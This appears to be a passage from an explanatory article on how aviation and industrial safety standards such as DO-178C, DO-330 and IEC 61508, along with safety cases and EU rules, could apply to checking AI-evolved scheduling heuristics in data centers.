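Aircraft makers have spent decades deciding how carefully to check code before lives depend on it. Their main guide is DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. Data-center operators don't have to follow it, but it describes in unusual detail how much checking is enough. Parts of it assume that a person wrote the code for a reason.

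### Levels A to E

Engineers first assess the safety of the whole aircraft to work out the worst outcome that a fault in each piece of software could cause. That outcome sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. One objective is that the source code follows the project's coding standard. The numbers in the table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, though other published counts of the objectives that need independence are slightly lower.

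| Level | Worst result of a failure | Accepted rate per flight hour | Objectives | Needing independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Up to 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 | Every condition (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | Up to 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 | Every decision |
| C | Major | Up to 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Above 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 5 | No set amount |
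| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The failure rates apply to the aircraft's systems, not to the software alone. Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing, so DO-178C requires particular kinds of work instead of a measured rate. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains.

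Developers must also provide traceability, which arc42's *DO-178C* describes as two-way links between the system's requirements and the software's requirements, design, code, tests and results. An auditor can use these links to find which requirement any line of code serves or which test covers any requirement.

The level depends on what a fault could do, so the same seven-line scoring function could be assigned any level. In a data center that recommends videos, it would probably be Level E. In one that routes emergency calls, a bad placement could kill people, so the function might be Level A. Operators could copy this step with little effort by recording the worst plausible result of a fault in each heuristic before deciding how to check it.

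### Four tests for a three-part rule

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. For Level A, they measure modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single yes-or-no question, and a decision combines conditions with words such as "and" and "or". According to a comparison by Rapita Systems, MC/DC requires tests in which every decision and every condition comes out both yes and no, and in which each condition changes the decision's outcome on its own. The tests must also use every entry and exit point in the program.

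Suppose the cluster scheduler keeps some machines in reserve for urgent jobs. It may place a job on a machine if

(the job is urgent or the machine is unreserved) and the machine has room

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Job is urgent | Machine is unreserved | Machine has room | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Place it |
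| 2 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Place it |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the job is urgent, and the result changes, so urgency alone can change the result. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the reservation, and tests 1 and 4 for the room.

A weaker standard would require only two tests, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no". Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)* uses this pair for a rule of the same form. If the programmer forgot to check for room, the code would pass both tests but fail test 4 by placing an urgent job on a full machine.

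MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. Finding those tests takes work. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA advises engineers to rewrite requirements, where possible, so that they don't combine conditions.

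MC/DC is of little use for the Borg function, which contains no conditions. One test with an ordinary job would achieve full coverage, even for Level A, without exposing the division by zero. DO-178C also requires robustness tests with abnormal inputs, which should include a job that requests no memory.

### Trusting the tool or checking its output

Engineers use software tools to write and check aircraft code, and a faulty tool can put a fault into the aircraft. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool, or show that engineers can rely on it. According to Rapita Systems, engineers need to qualify a tool when it meets one of DO-178C's objectives and nobody verifies its output. The next table gives the required tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. It follows guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Airborne Software Development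 Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also skip other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI search writes the code, so it belongs in the top row. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) uses a code generator as its main example of such a tool. A code generator translates a detailed design into source code. To qualify one, engineers write down every translation rule, check that each rule is correct, and test that the generator follows it. This takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software. Nobody can write down these rules for a language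 model, and an AI search starts from a seed program and a score to improve rather than a detailed design.

The other option is to verify everything the tool produces. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, told a conference of aviation authorities in September that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. An operator could therefore treat the search as an untrusted source of drafts. Full verification is practical for seven lines of arithmetic, but much less so for a 400-line program that a new search replaces every week.

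If engineers accept a simulator's results in place of their own tests, the simulator becomes a verification tool and needs qualification too. TQL-5 is fairly undemanding. Engineers must write down what they need the tool to do, show that it does so on the computers where they will use it, and consider its known bugs. They don't need any documents from the tool's maker. Few operators seem to have done even this for the simulators used to choose their heuristics.

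Pothon also describes what engineers should consider when a trusted tool checks the work of an untrusted one. The trusted tool must cover every required check and run in the right settings. One mistake must not be able to affect both tools, a condition that Meta's kernel files would fail because they include their own reference code. The untrusted tool also must not be able to interfere with the trusted one, and the caching rules that overwrote the simulator's own fields would fail this condition.

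Engineers could come to rely on an AI reviewer gradually. DO-330 lets them first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep records of its use. If the records show that another check never finds anything the tool missed, engineers can argue for dropping that check. But any change to the tool requires a new analysis of its effects, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

### Where an evolved rule gets stuck

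The first difficulty with the 40-line scheduling rule, which subtracts 0.37 from a machine's score for each job recently started there, is traceability. Engineers can trace some of its code to the requirement that no job goes to a machine without room, but they can't trace the penalty to any requirement. They could add one: "The score shall fall by 0.37 for each job started in the past minute." The documents would then look complete, but the engineers would have copied the requirement from the code, so a test against it would only check the code against itself.

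DO-178C uses the term "derived requirements" for requirements that don't follow from a higher-level one. Developers must explain why each exists and pass it to the people responsible for the safety assessment. Saying that 0.37 scored best on last month's recordings explains how the value was chosen, but not why it is safe.

A better solution is to write requirements about behavior and let trusted code enforce them. For example, trusted code could cap each machine at 20 new jobs a minute. That requirement would hold whatever the penalty was, so the engineers would need to justify the cap of 20 instead of the penalty of 0.37. They could then treat the penalty as configuration data, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. The FAA expects developers to have an approved process for such data, so a constant moved into a settings file would still need checking.

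Replacing the rule with the result of a new search creates another difficulty. The FAA requires a change impact analysis, in which engineers identify what has changed, what the change could affect and which checks they must repeat. This saves a lot of work when a programmer edits three lines. But a new search can return an entirely different program, so engineers may have to repeat nearly every check except those on the trusted code around the rule.

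Replacing the rule while the system is in use would be even harder to justify. FAA guidance calls for safeguards against accidentally enabling software loading during flight, whereas the Autopoiesis system described earlier is designed to load new code while serving users.

Engineers can design the system to reduce the burden. DO-178C allows a function to have a lower level if a separate monitor protects against its dangerous failures, as long as the monitor meets the higher level. An evolved rule with the old rule as a trusted fallback could be Level C or D in a system that would otherwise require Level A. The strictest checks would then apply to the monitor and the old rule, which change much less often.

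Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that language-model code that people accept with minimal review has no path to certification. They propose instead a loop in which a model drafts Java code, established engineering tools check it formally, and the developer never has to read the formal models. They describe the result as a step toward certification.

### Failure-rate targets in IEC 61508

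Many factories, chemical plants and other industrial sites use a different standard, IEC 61508. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used rarely |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
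| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A device that disconnects a power line about once a year belongs in the last column. A scheduler works constantly, so even SIL 2 would allow it at most one dangerous failure every 114 years.

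Engineers calculate these targets, which look more precise than DO-178C's objectives, mainly from the rates at which hardware wears out or breaks. Software doesn't wear out, so for software IEC 61508 lists techniques and recommends them more strongly at higher levels, much as DO-178C does. It advises against using AI to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 or above, but that advice doesn't cover ordinary code that an AI wrote beforehand.

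Standards bodies have begun to address AI tools directly. The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them, according to a June presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products.

### A short safety case

Safety cases are common in British nuclear power and defense. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of objectives, it starts from the claim that matters and sets out what would have to be true for that claim to hold. For the evolved scheduler, the claim could be that the new rule will not make any job wait longer than 30 minutes, as long as demand stays within the cluster's capacity.

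| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No job goes to a machine without room | A proof about the trusted code | Wrong records of free memory |
| The function always returns a valid score in time | A restricted language, a time limit and property-based tests | An input outside the tested range |
| The system changes to the old rule within 2 minutes once a job has waited 8 | Drills, including one with a frozen scheduler | A monitor that reads old data |
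| The old rule clears the delay within 20 minutes | Drills on a busy cluster with a large backlog | A worse starting state than in any drill |

The 20-minute figure is the weakest point because nobody can prove it, and next month's rule may leave the cluster in a state that takes longer to clear. Software could rerun the property-based tests on the new rule in minutes, but the engineers would have to repeat the last drill.

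This argument does not use the constant 0.37. The constant may waste capacity, but the claim about waiting does not depend on anyone explaining why the constant is there. That is an advantage over tracing each line to a requirement.

Safety cases can also be badly wrong. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An operator who wants to install a rule that saves money is tempted to make a similar assumption, so somebody with no stake in the release should try to refute the safety case.

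### Do the standards work?

The strongest evidence for DO-178C is aviation's record over a large number of flights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that investigators have attributed no commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. This does not count crashes in which the software correctly followed the wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed for this reason, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. An evolved heuristic has the same weakness when its evaluator measures the wrong thing.

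Critics also question how much each activity contributes. John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software*, argued that certification seems to work but that nobody knows exactly why. Backup systems, trained pilots, thorough accident investigations and manufacturers' caution in changing designs may also help keep aircraft safe. Andy German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported little difference in fault density between Level A and Level B military aircraft software, although MC/DC is one of the main requirements that Level A adds. But German counted faults in code rather than failures in flight, and both levels involve so much checking that a small difference would be hard to detect.

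Even specialists in MC/DC make modest claims for it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that nobody has found an objective way to measure software quality by testing, and that this is partly why the industry relies on coverage.

*DO-178C/ED-12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) explains that the people who revised the standard thought the previous version already matched effort to confidence, so they set out to improve it "without raising the bar". Defenders can also reply that DO-178C deliberately uses several overlapping checks, each of which may catch what another misses. Removing any one might make no visible difference even if the whole set is essential.

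That is a reasonable defense of using all of these practices together. It offers little support to an operator who adopts MC/DC and independent review without traceability and the safety assessment, because aviation's record comes from the combination.

### What regulators have addressed so far

Regulators have concentrated on AI that operates inside a product. EASA's first proposed AI rules for aviation, published in November 2025, cover systems that learn from data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that generative AI will be covered later. The comment period closed in March, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA (2026) proposed guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work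 with no person present. A fixed formula that an AI wrote before takeoff fits none of these descriptions well, and for now EASA's position on tools is more relevant to it.

After its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents, according to Unmanned Airspace. Disclosure would be a useful minimum requirement for evolved heuristics too.

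Other authorities have taken a similar position. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems that emphasize human oversight and safe ways to fail. A 2024 paper by the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada covers AI systems in nuclear applications. Both are more useful for AI agents that run equipment than for finished code that engineers can read.

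### The EU AI Act and ordinary change control

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The language model that proposes scheduling rules clearly meets this definition, but it is less obvious whether the finished rule does.

The Borg function calculates a score from four numbers the same way every time, which looks like ordinary software. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines place "classical heuristics", such as a traditional chess program, outside the Act's definition of an AI system. On the other hand, the Act's introduction excludes systems whose rules come "solely" from natural persons, and no person wrote the evolved formula. The guidelines also contrast classical heuristics with systems that learn from data, and a search selects its formula by running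 candidates on recorded data.

The more natural reading is that the Act does not cover a short, fixed formula. An AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, whereas the formula only calculates them, and failing to qualify for one exclusion does not change that. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could treat the search as part of how the system was built. The case for including Autopoiesis is much stronger because its language model keeps rewriting the rules after deployment.

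Even an AI system must meet the Act's strict requirements for critical infrastructure only if it is a safety component, for example in supplying electricity or operating critical digital infrastructure. A rule that only saves memory would probably not count as one.

Change-control rules apply no matter who or what wrote the code. EU rules require cloud and data-center providers to document changes and, depending on the risk, to test them and assess their effects before deployment. EU banks must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. In North America, the grid reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators of important control systems to keep a record of installed custom software, authorize changes to it, and check that a change has not weakened security. For the systems with the greatest potential impact, they must normally test a change before deploying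 it.

An evolved load-balancing rule could pass the CIP-010 checks and still balance the load badly, because those checks concern security. The European rules are broader, but they leave operators to decide how many tests to run, how long to wait between stages and when to turn the evolved rule off.
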